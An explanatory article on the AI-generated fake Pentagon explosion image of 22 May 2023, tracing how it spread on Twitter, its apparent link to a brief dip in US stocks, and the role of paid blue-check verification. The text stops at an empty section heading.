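# The fake Pentagon explosion image of May 2023 and the brief fall in US stocks

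## What happened on the morning of 22 May 2023

On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, a false report of an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense in Arlington, Virginia, spread on Twitter with an image that was probably AI-generated. US share prices dipped for a few minutes and recovered. The Arlington fire department denied the report at 10:27 a.m. Nobody has identified who made the image or why.

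Many of the accounts that repeated the claim had a blue check mark. For years, Twitter (X since July 2023) had given the mark free to accounts it judged "authentic, notable, and active", and had turned down most applicants, as Gizmodo (2023) explained that day. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it began selling the mark through the Twitter Blue subscription for $8 a month, with little or no checking of who was paying. In April 2023 Twitter removed the mark from most of the accounts that had received it under the old rules. Organisations could buy a gold check, and some government bodies had a grey one free. By May, a blue check therefore indicated that an account had a subscription but did not confirm who ran it.

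### The image

The picture shows a column of black smoke rising from the ground beside a pale, rectangular, official-looking building, with grass, concrete and a fence in front. The building is too tall to be the Pentagon and lacks its five-sided shape. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon explosion that wasn't shows perils of polluted information ecosystem* (2023) described this mismatch as obvious to anyone who knew the place. "There's no building that looks like that in Arlington," said Captain Nate Hiner, who handles the Arlington fire department's emergency communications, in The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*, a reprint of the Washington Post's report.

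The building in the picture is the wrong one, which is enough to show that the picture is false, but the evidence that an AI model made it comes from smaller faults. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, listed several for an Associated Press fact check that ran in the Dumas Clarion: the grass and concrete fade into each other, the fence is irregular, the windows do not match photographs of the Pentagon, and a black pole sticks out of the front of the pavement but is also part of the fence. Emmanuelle Saliba of ABC News seems to have noticed the same object, describing in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral* (2023) a streetlamp that stands both in front of the metal barrier and behind it.

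Nick Waters, a researcher at the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, reached the same view while the image was still spreading. In a post that Alt News (2023) reproduced in full, he said he was "confident" that the picture was AI-generated and told readers to look at the front of the building and the way the fence merges into the crowd barriers. He also noted that there were no other images, videos or first-hand witnesses, which is good evidence that no explosion happened but doesn't show how someone made the picture.

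The claim that the image was AI-generated, and not just fake, depends most on a remark by Farid in CNN's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion*. He pointed to structural mistakes in the building and the fence that would not be there if someone had added smoke to a real photograph. Renée DiResta, then research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in The Day that anyone with Photoshop experience could have made such an image, probably a better one. Her point that the hoax did not need AI is compatible with Farid's view that it used AI.

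Automated detection adds very little. Sarah Thompson of the fact-checking site Lead Stories ran two virtually identical copies of the picture through a commercial detector made by Hive Moderation, which gave one a 25.7 percent likelihood of being AI-generated and the other 89.5 percent (Thompson 2023, *Fact Check*). She took the higher figure as confirmation and the lower one as a false negative, but without the experts' reading there would be no reason to prefer one score to the other.

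The remaining evidence that the image was AI-generated is expert judgement based on its visible flaws. Several experts examined it independently and reached the same conclusion, which is probably right. Nobody has identified the program that generated it.

### Who posted it first

Bloomberg's reporters traced the image to Facebook. According to their story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral*, the account that first published the image had also posted material about QAnon, a conspiracy theory popular among supporters of Donald Trump. Facebook labeled the post "false information" and then blocked access to it. The story doesn't include the account's name or the time of the post, so the post cannot be checked against the earliest tweets.

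The earliest tweet with the image also came from an account that promoted QAnon and had a record of disinformation, according to the news agency AFP, whose report The New Arab published as *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). The original source remained unknown. A month later, Menn's *Viral Pentagon explosion hoax took off from pro-Russian accounts*, in the Washington Post, named an account matching that description, @CBKNEWS121, as the earliest confirmed poster, based on research by the newspaper, the misinformation-tracking firm Alethea and others. The account mixed QAnon references with praise for Trump and Vladimir Putin. One of the two copies of the image that Thompson tested came from it.

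Saliba reported that a verified account calling itself a media and news organisation posted at 8:42 a.m., but said ABC could not confirm that this was the first post. Saliba gave no time zone, and the story also ran on the website of ABC's station in Houston, which is an hour behind Washington. If the time was Central, the post appeared at 9:42 a.m. Eastern.

ABC's 8:42 is more likely to be Eastern time. *Fighting Russian Anti-Ukrainian Disinformation with Nebula Social Media Intelligence* (2023), by Accrete, a company that sells social media analysis software, dates the first mentions by @CBKNEWS121 to between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m. "EST". EST is winter time and an hour off in May, but Accrete evidently meant New York time, because it puts the fall in share prices at about 10:07 "EST" and CNN has the fall beginning at 10:06. ABC's 8:42 is then within Accrete's window, and the two may well be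 describing the same post, though neither says so. Deleted tweets limit how firmly this can be established, as Accrete acknowledges.

The Washington television station WUSA9 instead reported that the image was "originally shared" just after 9 a.m. by OSINTdefender, an account that describes itself as an open-source intelligence monitor, and that the account removed the tweet about an hour later. The station presumably meant Eastern time, in which case OSINTdefender was early but not first. The Washington Examiner reported that the image reached the internet only after the stock market opened at 9:30. If the 8:42 post is genuine, the Examiner's timing is nearly an hour too late, and the image had been on Twitter for well over an hour before the claim spread widely.

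Accrete concluded that "Kremlin-run or aligned accounts" had spread the story deliberately, to distract from a raid on the Russian region of Belgorod. Its evidence is that the accounts were linked to pro-Kremlin sources and shared pro-Kremlin opinions, which does not show that anyone directed them. Cyabra, another social media analysis firm, told ABC that the verified accounts involved did not appear to be coordinated.

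### From ten o'clock to the denial

The image began to spread faster just before 10 a.m. Accrete counted ten accounts that had shared it by then, six of them between 9:57 and 9:59. Within minutes the claim reached the headline accounts, which repost short market news for traders, often without naming a source.

| Eastern time, a.m. | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:42 (zone inferred) | A verified, self-described news account posts the image | Saliba |
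| Just after 9:00 (zone inferred) | OSINTdefender posts the image | WUSA9 |
| By 10:03 | The Russian state broadcaster RT repeats the claim | Accrete |
| 10:06 | The headline accounts Walter Bloomberg and Breaking Market News post the claim as text | The Day |
| 10:08 | CheddarFlow, a stock-market news account, posts it as text | The Day |
| 10:10 | Captain Hiner gets his first call | The Day |
| 10:11 | Bloomberg Feed posts the claim with the image | The Day |
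| About 10:15 | Republic TV in India puts the claim on air | Alt News |
| 10:17 | Walter Bloomberg says that the account behind the report has deleted its tweet | The Day |
| 10:24 | Walter Bloomberg relays a Pentagon spokesperson's denial | The Day |
| 10:27 | The Arlington fire department posts its denial | The Day |

The posts at 10:06 had no picture. Walter Bloomberg, a nine-year-old account with more than 650,000 followers and no known connection to the Bloomberg company, wrote only "Large Explosion near The Pentagon Complex in Washington D.C. - Initial Report." It is unclear where the account got this, and its owner did not answer the Washington Post's messages. Breaking Market News, with 386,000 followers, posted in the same minute and gave its source as "TWITTER SOURCES".

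Bloomberg Feed, which had no tie to the company either, used almost exactly Walter Bloomberg's wording five minutes later and added the image. It became the best-known culprit because it had a blue check and looked like a real Bloomberg feed. It had fewer than 1,000 followers, although it had tweeted 224,000 times since its creation the previous August, on some days thousands of times. The Washington Post's first-day story treats the picture as a new addition to a text-only rumour, but the newspaper's later finding about @CBKNEWS121 showed that the image had already been circulating for some time. Twitter suspended Bloomberg Feed the same morning.

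The deletion notice at 10:17 did not name the account that had deleted its tweet. It may have been OSINTdefender, if WUSA9 is right that the account took its post down around 10:00, but others were also withdrawing the claim. *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked* (Kertscher, 2023) describes a user who posted the smoke picture, mentioning "initial reports", and wrote eleven minutes later that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack. The financial site ZeroHedge also deleted its tweet and told its followers that the photo was a confirmed fake.

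### RT and Republic TV

RT posted "Reports of an explosion near the Pentagon in Washington DC" from an account with a gold check and more than three million followers. It deleted the tweet "hours" later according to Gizmodo, or "minutes" later according to Snopes (2023).

Alt News reports that Republic TV, an English-language news channel in India, showed the image at around 7:45 p.m. Indian time (10:15 a.m. in Washington) over tickers such as "RT reports explosion near Pentagon". The anchor admitted having no official information about the cause of the blast and cited reports "from RT especially", according to Newslaundry's *Is it real or is it AI?* (2023). The channel then brought on a professor of geopolitics, Madhav Das Nalapat, to discuss the causes and consequences of the supposed explosion. Times Now Navbharat, News18 Madhya Pradesh, First India News and Zee News also ran the story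 in some form.

Republic tweeted a retraction at 11:31 a.m. Eastern, saying that RT had deleted its post and that it had "pulled back the newsbreak" itself. The time comes from the tweet's identification number, which encodes when it was posted and appears in a link preserved by Newslaundry. (The same method dates Arlington's denial to 10:27, which agrees with the Washington Post.) RT had therefore deleted its tweet by 11:31, at most about an hour and a half after posting it, so "hours" overstates how long it was up. Republic publicly withdrew the story just over an hour after Arlington's denial.

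The next day, RT told the Associated Press by email that it had "made the public aware of reports circulating" and corrected them once it had established their "provenance and veracity". By that account, RT published the reports before checking where they came from, and Republic relied on RT in the meantime.

### How Arlington checked

Hiner was in a meeting when the first call came at 10:10. He stepped out and checked the department's emergency software, First Due, which monitors dispatch and notifies him whenever crews go out to a major incident. It had sent him nothing. Next he looked at a laptop-like terminal that displays all of the county's open 911 incidents. It showed no fire calls, medical calls or other incidents near the Pentagon.

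He opened Twitter only after that, expecting to find people describing what they could see, but he found the picture and no eyewitnesses. He contacted spokesmen at the Department of Defense and at the Pentagon Force Protection Agency, the police force that guards the building. At 10:27 he posted the denial from the fire department's account: "There is NO explosion or incident taking place at or near the Pentagon reservation".

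Hiner estimated that he needed about five minutes to realise the reports were false. That would have been around 10:15, about twelve minutes before the denial and five minutes after the call. He consulted the other two bodies during those twelve minutes. It is hard to fault him for this, since the Pentagon has its own police and a mistaken all-clear would have been far worse than a slow one. People at the Pentagon had even less doubt. Carla Babb, Voice of America's Pentagon correspondent, tweeted that people inside the building had "absolutely no idea about any explosion".

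### The reach of the denial

By 4 p.m., Arlington's denial had 78,000 views. Walter Bloomberg's first post had passed 730,000 by 1:50 p.m., more than nine times as many. Two other posts, both from 10:09, drew over 500,000 views within hours, according to Science Times (2023), which cites the broadcaster CNA. RT's tweet got about 38,000 views before it disappeared, a small number for an account of that size and far below the "millions" that the Washington Examiner attributed to RT and foreign news broadcasts.

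Arlington's smaller following explains only part of the gap. Walter Bloomberg sent its own corrections at 10:17 and 10:24 to the same followers who had received the false report, and they too got hundreds of thousands fewer views than it did. Sam Gregory, the executive director of the human rights organisation Witness, told the Washington Post that institutional debunking "moves slower and doesn't reach the same people". The view counts support his point about reach, but they include views from the afternoon, and some of those 730,000 views must have come from people who had already heard that the story was false and went to look. A count for 10:27 would be more useful, but nobody has published one.

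When Gizmodo looked later on Monday, most of the top results for "Pentagon" on Twitter were debunks. Cyabra found about 3,785 accounts that had mentioned the false claim. Dawn's *Fact check* (2023) reports a keyword count of over 34,000 tweets with the words "Pentagon Explosion" in 24 hours, a total that would include denials and jokes. On 23 May, a Facebook user posted a video with one of the tweets in the background. The user shouted that America was under attack, then admitted less than a minute in that it was a joke.

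## Whether an AI-generated image moved the market

Bloomberg's reporters described the dip as "possibly the first instance of an AI-generated image moving the market", and both the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) carried the description. The next day, Jim Reid, Deutsche Bank's head of global economics and thematic research, warned that AI-driven fake news could be a hazard for markets if it can really shift asset prices, according to Hetzner's *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls* (2023). Reid thought the problem could grow over the following months and years, particularly if the images became more convincing.

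"This isn't an AI issue, per se," Renée DiResta said in the Washington Post report that The Day reprinted. She was more worried that the cues people used to judge breaking news on Twitter had become useless just as everyone gained the means to make realistic fakes. In DT Next's *AI: Are stock markets ready for it?*, Nir Vulkan, a professor of business economics at Oxford, takes a view closer to hers than to Bloomberg's. He points out that markets have always reacted to rumours and usually correct once the truth comes out.

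Both camps accept that a false report probably made stock prices fall, but they disagree about how much the image contributed. If the same words without an image would have caused the same dip, AI was incidental. The times and prices from that morning partly answer this question, but the published prices are inconsistent and must be reconciled first.

### The size of the dip

Most reports measured the fall on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. CNN gave readings for particular minutes. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* (2023) repeated a figure from the news site Insider, and AFP's report in The New Arab measured the fall from Friday's close. WSB-TV (2023) reproduced a tweet with the largest figure, from the financial newsletter the Kobeissi Letter.

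| Source | Starting point | End point | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 10:06 | 10:09 | 0.17%, or 7 points |
| The Independent, from Insider | 10:06 | 10:10 | 0.26%, or 11 points |
| The New Arab, from AFP | Friday's close | The low | 0.29%, or 12 points |
| The Day | Not stated | Four minutes later | 85 points on the Dow, or 0.25% |
| WSB-TV, from the Kobeissi Letter | Not stated | "In minutes" | 30 points, or 0.72% |

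The conversions between points and percentages use Friday's closing levels, 4,191.98 for the S&P 500 and 33,426.63 for the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Both levels can be calculated from the changes listed in the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 5/22/2023* (2023).

The sources measure the fall from different starting points, but for most of them this makes little difference. At 10:06 the S&P 500 was 0.02 percent above Friday's close, less than one point, so AFP's low was 0.31 percent below the 10:06 level. Something else must explain the gap between AFP's figure and Insider's 0.26 percent. Insider may have read the index at 10:10 and missed the exact low. It may also have used a different index, since The Independent writes only of "the US stock market". CNN reported the index 0.15 percent below Friday's close at 10:09, about half as far below as AFP's low, and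 above Friday's close again by 10:11. The low therefore probably came between those two readings, in which case the index regained about 12 points in under two minutes.

The Kobeissi Letter's figure of 30 points is harder to explain. The Polish broker XTB gave the same figure in *Big fake news about a large explosion at Pentagon moved markets* (2023), reporting that its US500 contract, a product for betting on the S&P 500, dropped 30 points to 4,180. That is almost exactly AFP's low, so the accounts differ on where the fall started. A 30-point drop to 4,180 starts from 4,210, about 17 points above CNN's figure for the index at 10:06. The broker's contract may have traded above the index, or someone may have counted from a high earlier in the morning. If the count began at an earlier high, prices would have lost more than half of the 30 points before the headline accounts posted anything.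 XTB's chart uses five-minute bars, which are too coarse to show which explanation is right.

The Kobeissi Letter also wrote of a "$500 billion market cap swing". According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q2 2023 Buybacks Decline 18.8%, As Sector Expenditures Shift Again* (2023), the companies in the index were worth $32.13 trillion at the end of 2022, when the index stood at 3,839.50. One index point was therefore worth about $8.37 billion, a ratio that changes little over a few months. At that ratio, the index was worth about $35.1 trillion on 22 May, which fits S&P's totals of $34.3 trillion for the end of March and $37.2 trillion for the end of June.

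A 30-point fall comes to about $250 billion, so the claim of a $500 billion swing works only if it counts the fall and the rebound together. The word "swing" allows that reading, but a reader would easily take it to mean a loss. A $500 billion loss would have required a fall of 60 points, or 1.4 percent, and nobody reported a fall close to that size. AFP's low implies a fall of about $100 billion, or about $200 billion with the rebound included. Even these amounts were only on paper, because the calculation applies the latest price to every share in the index, including the great majority that nobody sold in those few minutes.

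### Image or text

Bloomberg Feed, the best-known of the accounts involved, cannot have started the fall because it posted the image at 10:11, when the S&P 500 was already back above Friday's close. The two headline accounts that posted at 10:06, just as prices began to drop, used only text, so anyone who sold because of those posts was reacting to the text rather than the image.

But the image was already spreading on Twitter, and the text reports may well have come from it. Breaking Market News credited "TWITTER SOURCES", and Walter Bloomberg later said that "the Twitter account" behind the report had deleted its tweet, which suggests that Walter Bloomberg had also relied on a tweet. The earliest posts anyone has traced included the image. Most likely, the image prompted the text reports, which then prompted the selling. The first step is an inference, because the owner of Walter Bloomberg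 has never explained where the report came from.

The image does not seem to have moved prices by itself. If the reported posts at 8:42 and shortly after 9:00 are genuine, the picture was public for the first 36 minutes of trading, and at 10:06 the index was still at Friday's level. Few people had seen the picture by then, which weakens this evidence. But prices fell only when the claim, without the picture, reached accounts that traders follow. Bloomberg's sentence is defensible if "moving the market" includes starting a rumour that others turned into a headline. DiResta's point also holds, because a doctored photograph, or an old one of another fire, could have started the same rumour.

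It seems unlikely that the dip coincided with the rumour by chance. Stocks fell sharply when the headlines appeared and recovered fully within minutes. Marcelo (2023), in *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, adds that Treasury bonds and gold briefly rose, as they tend to when investors look for safer investments. Still, the rumour may have had less to do with the dip than most reports assumed. Snopes wrote only that the picture "may have caused" it. Investors were nervous that morning about a possible default by the US government, with a meeting on the debt ceiling due later in the day, and Hetzner reports that the yield on one-month Treasury bills had reached a record 5.9 percent. A move of 0.3 percent on such a day could have happened without the rumour.

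The recovery came earlier than several accounts imply. According to CNN, the S&P 500 was positive again by 10:11 and the Dow had fully recovered by 10:13. Walter Bloomberg's first correction came at 10:17, and the official denials came later. AFP's longer estimate of a ten-minute dip, counted from 10:06, also ends before the first correction. Hetzner therefore has the order wrong in writing that the reaction was brief "after the Pentagon confirmed there had been no explosion". Bloomberg's version, in which the index rebounded as news of the hoax emerged, can be right only if traders were acting on unofficial doubts. Some Twitter users, including Nick Waters, questioned the picture before any official did, but nobody has established whether traders were responding to them or had simply noticed that no news agency was reporting an explosion.

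More detailed price data could settle much of this. A tweet's ID shows when it was posted to the millisecond, and exchanges record trades at least as precisely. Comparing the two could show whether selling began before 10:06 and, if so, whether it followed RT's post or a post from one of the smaller accounts that had shared the image. It could also show whether prices fell in a single step after Walter Bloomberg's headline or in several steps as more accounts repeated it, and whether the rebound began after a particular post. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for 22 May.

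### How a headline becomes a fall in prices

Some trading firms use software that turns the words of a news item into an order within a fraction of a second. As Stephen Gandel described it in Fortune in 2013, news services tag the individual words in a story and score each for how good or bad it is, and the trading program adds up the scores. A sentence containing "bombing" and "White House" would get a very negative total. By 2009 one supplier, StreamBase, was letting its clients feed tweets into such programs. Adam Kobeissi, the editor of the newsletter behind the $500 billion claim, told Marcelo that this kind of trading, triggered by each new headline, was behind many of the market's moves.

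Bad news pushes stock prices down partly because investors sell and partly because other traders cancel their offers to buy. A seller usually deals with a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. After bad news, the market maker can lose money on its offer to buy, because faster traders can sell to it at the old price before it reacts, so its best response is to cancel the offer. With fewer offers left, each new sell order pushes the price down further than it would have a minute earlier.

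Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, studied trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange after another false report on Twitter. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's account to report explosions at the White House. Baldauf and Mollner ranked the exchange's member firms by how fast they had traded that morning, and adjusted for how much each had been trading before the news. In the moments after the tweet, a faster firm filled 11.55 fewer lots of other traders' orders per second than a slower one (a lot is usually 100 shares). In the period that followed, the faster firm returned with new prices and filled 46.29 more lots per second than the slower one. The slower firms were left with the bad trades. Some firms on the exchange are contractually required to keep quoting prices, but Baldauf and Mollner found no systematic sign that this made a difference once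 they accounted for speed.

There is good evidence that trading programs read Twitter directly. *Social media, high-frequency trading, and market making after-hours* (Scharnowski, 2026) compared Donald Trump's tweets from January to November 2020 with the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, at intervals of a tenth of a second. Volatility rose within a second of a tweet, faster than people can read and trade, and returned to normal after about ten seconds. The supply of offers to buy and sell shrank and recovered at the same pace. The effect was much stronger outside normal trading hours, when market makers are free to stay away. The Pentagon rumour reached traders at 10:06 in the morning, during normal trading hours, so the same headline at seven in the evening might have done more damage.

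These timings make it harder to attribute the 2023 dip to trading software alone. Prices took three or four minutes to reach their low, which is very slow for software that reacts in under a second. Programs may have sold in several bursts as more accounts repeated the headline, as CheddarFlow did at 10:08. Or people may have done much of the selling, and programs that follow price trends added to it.

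In 2013, humans seem to have made the first trades after the Associated Press tweet, with computers joining in once the selling had started. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who drew this conclusion, told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, far too late for a program that had read it.

*AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) calls the 2023 episode a "Market Bombing" attack in which AI systems that track social media picked up the signal and began selling short (betting on a fall). No public trading records show that any AI system did this, and calling it an attack assumes a motive that nobody has established.

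### Other false reports

Pat O'Hare of the market analysis firm Briefing.com accepted that trading machines had probably picked up the false report, but he told AFP that the fall was small for such seemingly bad news. The 2013 hack supports his view. The fake tweet, which also claimed that Barack Obama had been injured, was 71 characters long and had no picture. According to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*, the main indexes lost about 1 percent within minutes. That was about three times the percentage fall in 2023. Reuters put the S&P 500's loss at $136.5 billion, but most indexes recovered and closed higher.

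The difference is probably due to the source of each report. In 2013 the report came from the real account of one of the world's largest news agencies, while in 2023 it came from accounts that named no source or cited only "Twitter sources". The comparison isn't exact, because a claim about an injured president is also more alarming than one about smoke near the Pentagon. Still, it suggests that a trusted source adds more to a false report's effect on the market than a picture does.

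A false report about a single company can do far more harm. On 8 September 2008, a six-year-old newspaper article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what followed. Google's news service had indexed the article, which apparently carried no date. An employee of a financial information company found it, mistook it for news of a new bankruptcy and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional investors at about 10:53 a.m. The parent company's shares, then trading at $11.85, began to plunge at 10:57 and reached $3.00 three minutes later, down 76 percent from the previous close. The price had recovered to around $8 by the time Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07.

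Trading resumed at 12:30, more than an hour after Bloomberg carried the airline's denial, and the shares still closed 11.2 percent down. Carvalho and colleagues used a model based on the wider market, airline shares and the oil price to estimate what the price would have been without the false report. The shares did not return to the predicted level until the seventh day. Shares in four other large US airlines, which the report was not about, fell by between 26 and 32 percent at their lowest and also took days to recover.

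Carvalho and colleagues considered possible reasons why the damage lasted, such as the airline's exposure to the banking crisis then under way, but found no support for any of them. The S&P 500 closed 0.65 points up on the day of the Pentagon hoax, so the market as a whole suffered no comparable lasting damage.

The closest parallel to 2023 came in April 2025, when a false report sent stock prices up. *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, traces the report to a television interview in which Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, declined to say whether Trump would pause his new tariffs for 90 days. Posts on X turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account called Hammer Capital, with about 1,100 followers and a paid blue check,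 seems to have posted it first, at around 10:11 a.m. By 10:12, traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering. About a minute later, Walter Bloomberg, which had posted the Pentagon rumour at 10:06 two years earlier, repeated the headline to its more than 850,000 followers. CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The White House denied the report, and Walter Bloomberg deleted its post.

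Dow Jones Market Data put the swing in share values at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, a window that opens three minutes before Hammer Capital's post. The starting time may have been chosen for convenience, but Hammer Capital told NPR that the news came from "trading desks", so the rumour may have been circulating among traders before it appeared on X. The Walter Bloomberg account spread both the 2023 hoax and the 2025 rumour, but in 2025 the rally had begun before it posted. The 2025 rumour involved no image and no sign of AI, and it moved far more money than the Pentagon hoax.

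No synthetic image or video from 2024 to 2026 appears to have demonstrably moved prices. If AI-generated images were an important new way to move markets, more cases should have turned up as the technology improved. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reviews incidents involving synthetic images from March 2023 to July 2026, including fake photographs of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport and a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. It connects only the Pentagon image with a fall in share prices, and says only that the two coincided. City AM's *How AI hoaxes could move markets* likewise uses the 2013 hack as its market example, then discusses fakes that someone might make in future. A small move in a single company's shares would be easy to miss, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. If the Pentagon image moved prices at all, it did so through what other people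 said about it.

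## How much paid verification on Twitter contributed

Critics blamed Twitter's paid badges for the hoax the same day. The journalist Andy Campbell, in a tweet that Hetzner reproduced, called Bloomberg Feed a "prime example of the dangers in the pay-to-verify system". A paid badge could have made the false report more believable or shown it to more people. There is some evidence for both effects, but the headline accounts that brought the rumour to traders already had large followings and probably did not need the help.

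### From identity check to subscription

*Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2023) says that Twitter began verifying accounts in 2009, after finding that removing impostors once they appeared was not enough. Applicants had to prove who they were, for example with a photo of a driving licence. Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022 and began selling the blue check on 9 November without requiring proof of identity.

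Impostors soon bought badges. One account, @EliLillyandCo, posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The tweet partly satirized the price of insulin, but it left patients and healthcare providers hopeful and confused. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, by which time Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars. Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much of the fall the tweet caused, so the case is stronger evidence that a bought badge could fool people than that it could move a share price.

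Twitter stopped selling the badge on 11 November and resumed on 12 December, according to *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, a policy review by Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024). Buyers now needed a working phone number and an account at least 30 days old. Musk had also promised manual checks of every verified account, but it is unclear whether Twitter ever made them. A Washington Post journalist got a badge for a fake account of Senator Ed Markey by renaming an existing account and buying a temporary phone number.

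Until April 2023, the old and paid badges looked identical in a post, and a reader had to open the profile and click on the badge to tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues checked 2.85 million accounts that had tweeted in English in October 2022. In January 2023, about 23,300 of them had a paid badge and had never had the old one, while about 20,200 had passed the old checks. More than half of the blue checks in the sample therefore already gave no assurance of identity.

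### The arguments over charging

Musk argued that a subscription was an effective deterrent because it "significantly increases the cost" of bots and fake accounts. This makes sense for anyone who needs many accounts, since 10,000 of them at $8 a month each would cost $80,000 a month. But the fee deters bots only if accounts that don't pay lose something, such as visibility, so Musk's argument also supports giving paying accounts more reach.

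Musk's critics objected that Twitter was now selling a badge that people still read as proof of identity, and some saw the scheme mainly as a way to raise revenue. There is evidence that some buyers wanted the badge to look legitimate, and an $8 fee would not deter anyone who expected to earn more than that by doing so. Xiao and colleagues read the recent tweets of 157 paid accounts, 173 accounts with the old badge and 149 random ones. The paid accounts promoted particular cryptocurrencies or NFTs (tradable digital tokens) significantly more often than either other group.

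The Pentagon hoax supports the critics here, because it did not require a large network of accounts, and a fee that makes 10,000 accounts expensive does nothing to stop a single account. Jules Gross of Cyabra, the firm that found no sign of coordination, told Saliba that "just a single account was able to achieve virality and cause maximum chaos".

Still, Bloomberg Feed probably should not have had a badge under the new rules either. The rules barred paid accounts from impersonating an organisation, and Bloomberg Feed used Bloomberg's name despite having no connection with it. The account was about nine months old, so the minimum age requirement did not stop it. Twitter might have been able to deny it a badge by enforcing the existing rules more strictly, without returning to the old system.

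### Who had a badge on 22 May

Of the roughly 3,785 accounts that Cyabra found mentioning the false claim, only dozens were verified. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, they made up less than 3 percent. That share doesn't measure their influence, since one account can reach more people than thousands of others combined. Gross thought, probably rightly, that the badge "may well have contributed" to making the account behind the viral post look authentic.

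Reports differ on the colour of RT's badge. Gizmodo described it as gold and paid for, as did a tweet that day by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. An NPR story published by Michigan Public, *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon were probably created*, counts RT among the blue-check accounts. Gold is more likely, because Gizmodo and Tufekci were describing RT's badge specifically, while NPR was describing a group of accounts. Either way, the account did belong to RT, and the old system might well have verified it too, since it checked who ran an account and not whether its posts were true.

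| Account | Badge | Followers | Source for the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described news account, 8:42 post | Verified, colour not given | Not given | Saliba |
| Walter Bloomberg | Not reported | Over 650,000 | None |
| Breaking Market News | Not reported | 386,000 | None |
| CheddarFlow | Not reported | 150,000 | None |
| Bloomberg Feed | Blue | Under 1,000 | Gizmodo |
| RT | Gold, or blue | Over 3 million | Gizmodo; Michigan Public |
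| Arlington fire department | Grey ("silver") | Not given | The Day |
| Pentagon Force Protection Agency | None | Not given | The Day |

The critics' best evidence is that Bloomberg Feed, which was not part of Bloomberg, had a verification badge while the Pentagon's own police force did not. According to The Day, the force had not paid for a blue check and Twitter had not given it a grey one. But the denial that the force shared came from the Arlington fire department, which did have a badge, so readers could find a verified official source by 10:27.

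Bloomberg Feed had few followers and posted late, which suggests that paid verification did not have a large effect. The 8:42 post, if it was genuine, also suggests this, because it came from a verified account, yet Accrete found only four accounts that had shared the image before 9:57. Even allowing for deleted tweets, a badge alone did not make the image spread. Some of the headline accounts may also have had blue checks, but people who followed Walter Bloomberg for its headlines had a reason to trust it apart from any badge.

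### Whether badges made the claim more believable

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 US adults in January 2023, recruited online to match the population in age, gender and race. They asked participants which of nine requirements an account had to meet to get a badge. For Twitter's blue check, 52 percent wrongly thought that the platform confirmed the owner's identity, and 57 percent knew that it required payment. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 25 people knew that the check required payment but still thought that Twitter had confirmed the owner's identity.

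Other badges confused people even more. 87 percent of respondents said they did not know what the grey check meant, and only 5 percent correctly linked it to government. Very few readers are therefore likely to have understood the grey check on Arlington's denial.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about 22 May. Eighty-eight percent of participants failed a question meant to check their attention. Xiao and colleagues kept them in the sample because their written answers were sensible and the question seems to have been confusing. The survey was also done before Twitter withdrew the old badges in April, so more people may have understood the change by the day of the hoax.

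A reader can also mistake a badge for proof of identity without believing the post beneath it. When Xiao and colleagues asked what "verified" meant, only 7 percent of respondents mentioned credibility or factual reliability. Two 2019 studies reviewed in the same paper found that Twitter's badge did little to make people believe a tweet.

Later in 2023, Powers and colleagues tested how verification badges affected belief, with 1,600 US participants. Each person saw two contradictory posts, only one with a badge, and judged which was more likely to be correct. Some saw two accounts claiming to be the same police department, one warning of a bomb threat at a shopping plaza and the other calling the reports false. Others saw two doctors disagreeing about coffee. The researchers randomly chose which post got the badge, so any overall preference for verified posts must have come from the badge.

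Overall, 44 percent favoured the verified post, 24 percent favoured the other and 32 percent thought that either could be right. Participants favoured the verified post more when the posts were about the bomb threat than when they were about coffee. Whether the posts looked like Twitter's or Facebook's made no measurable difference, although Facebook still checked identity documents and Twitter did not. Participants then read a made-up verification policy and judged the same posts again. They trusted the verified post more if the policy required government ID or limited verification to well-known accounts, but a fee made no difference.

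People gave Twitter's badge as much weight as one backed by an identity check, and reconsidered only when someone explained the rules. This supports part of the critics' case and suggests that dropping the identity check did more damage than charging $8.

The experiment differs from the hoax in two important ways. On 22 May, readers had no official denial to compare with the false report for about the first 20 minutes. The experiment's police and doctors were also fictional, while Bloomberg is a name people already trust. A badge that adds little to an unknown doctor's credibility could add much more to a fake Bloomberg account's, because anyone who takes it as proof of identity will think the report comes from a real news agency. The badge may have made people much more likely to believe Bloomberg Feed, but few people followed the account.

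### Whether badges gave the claim more reach

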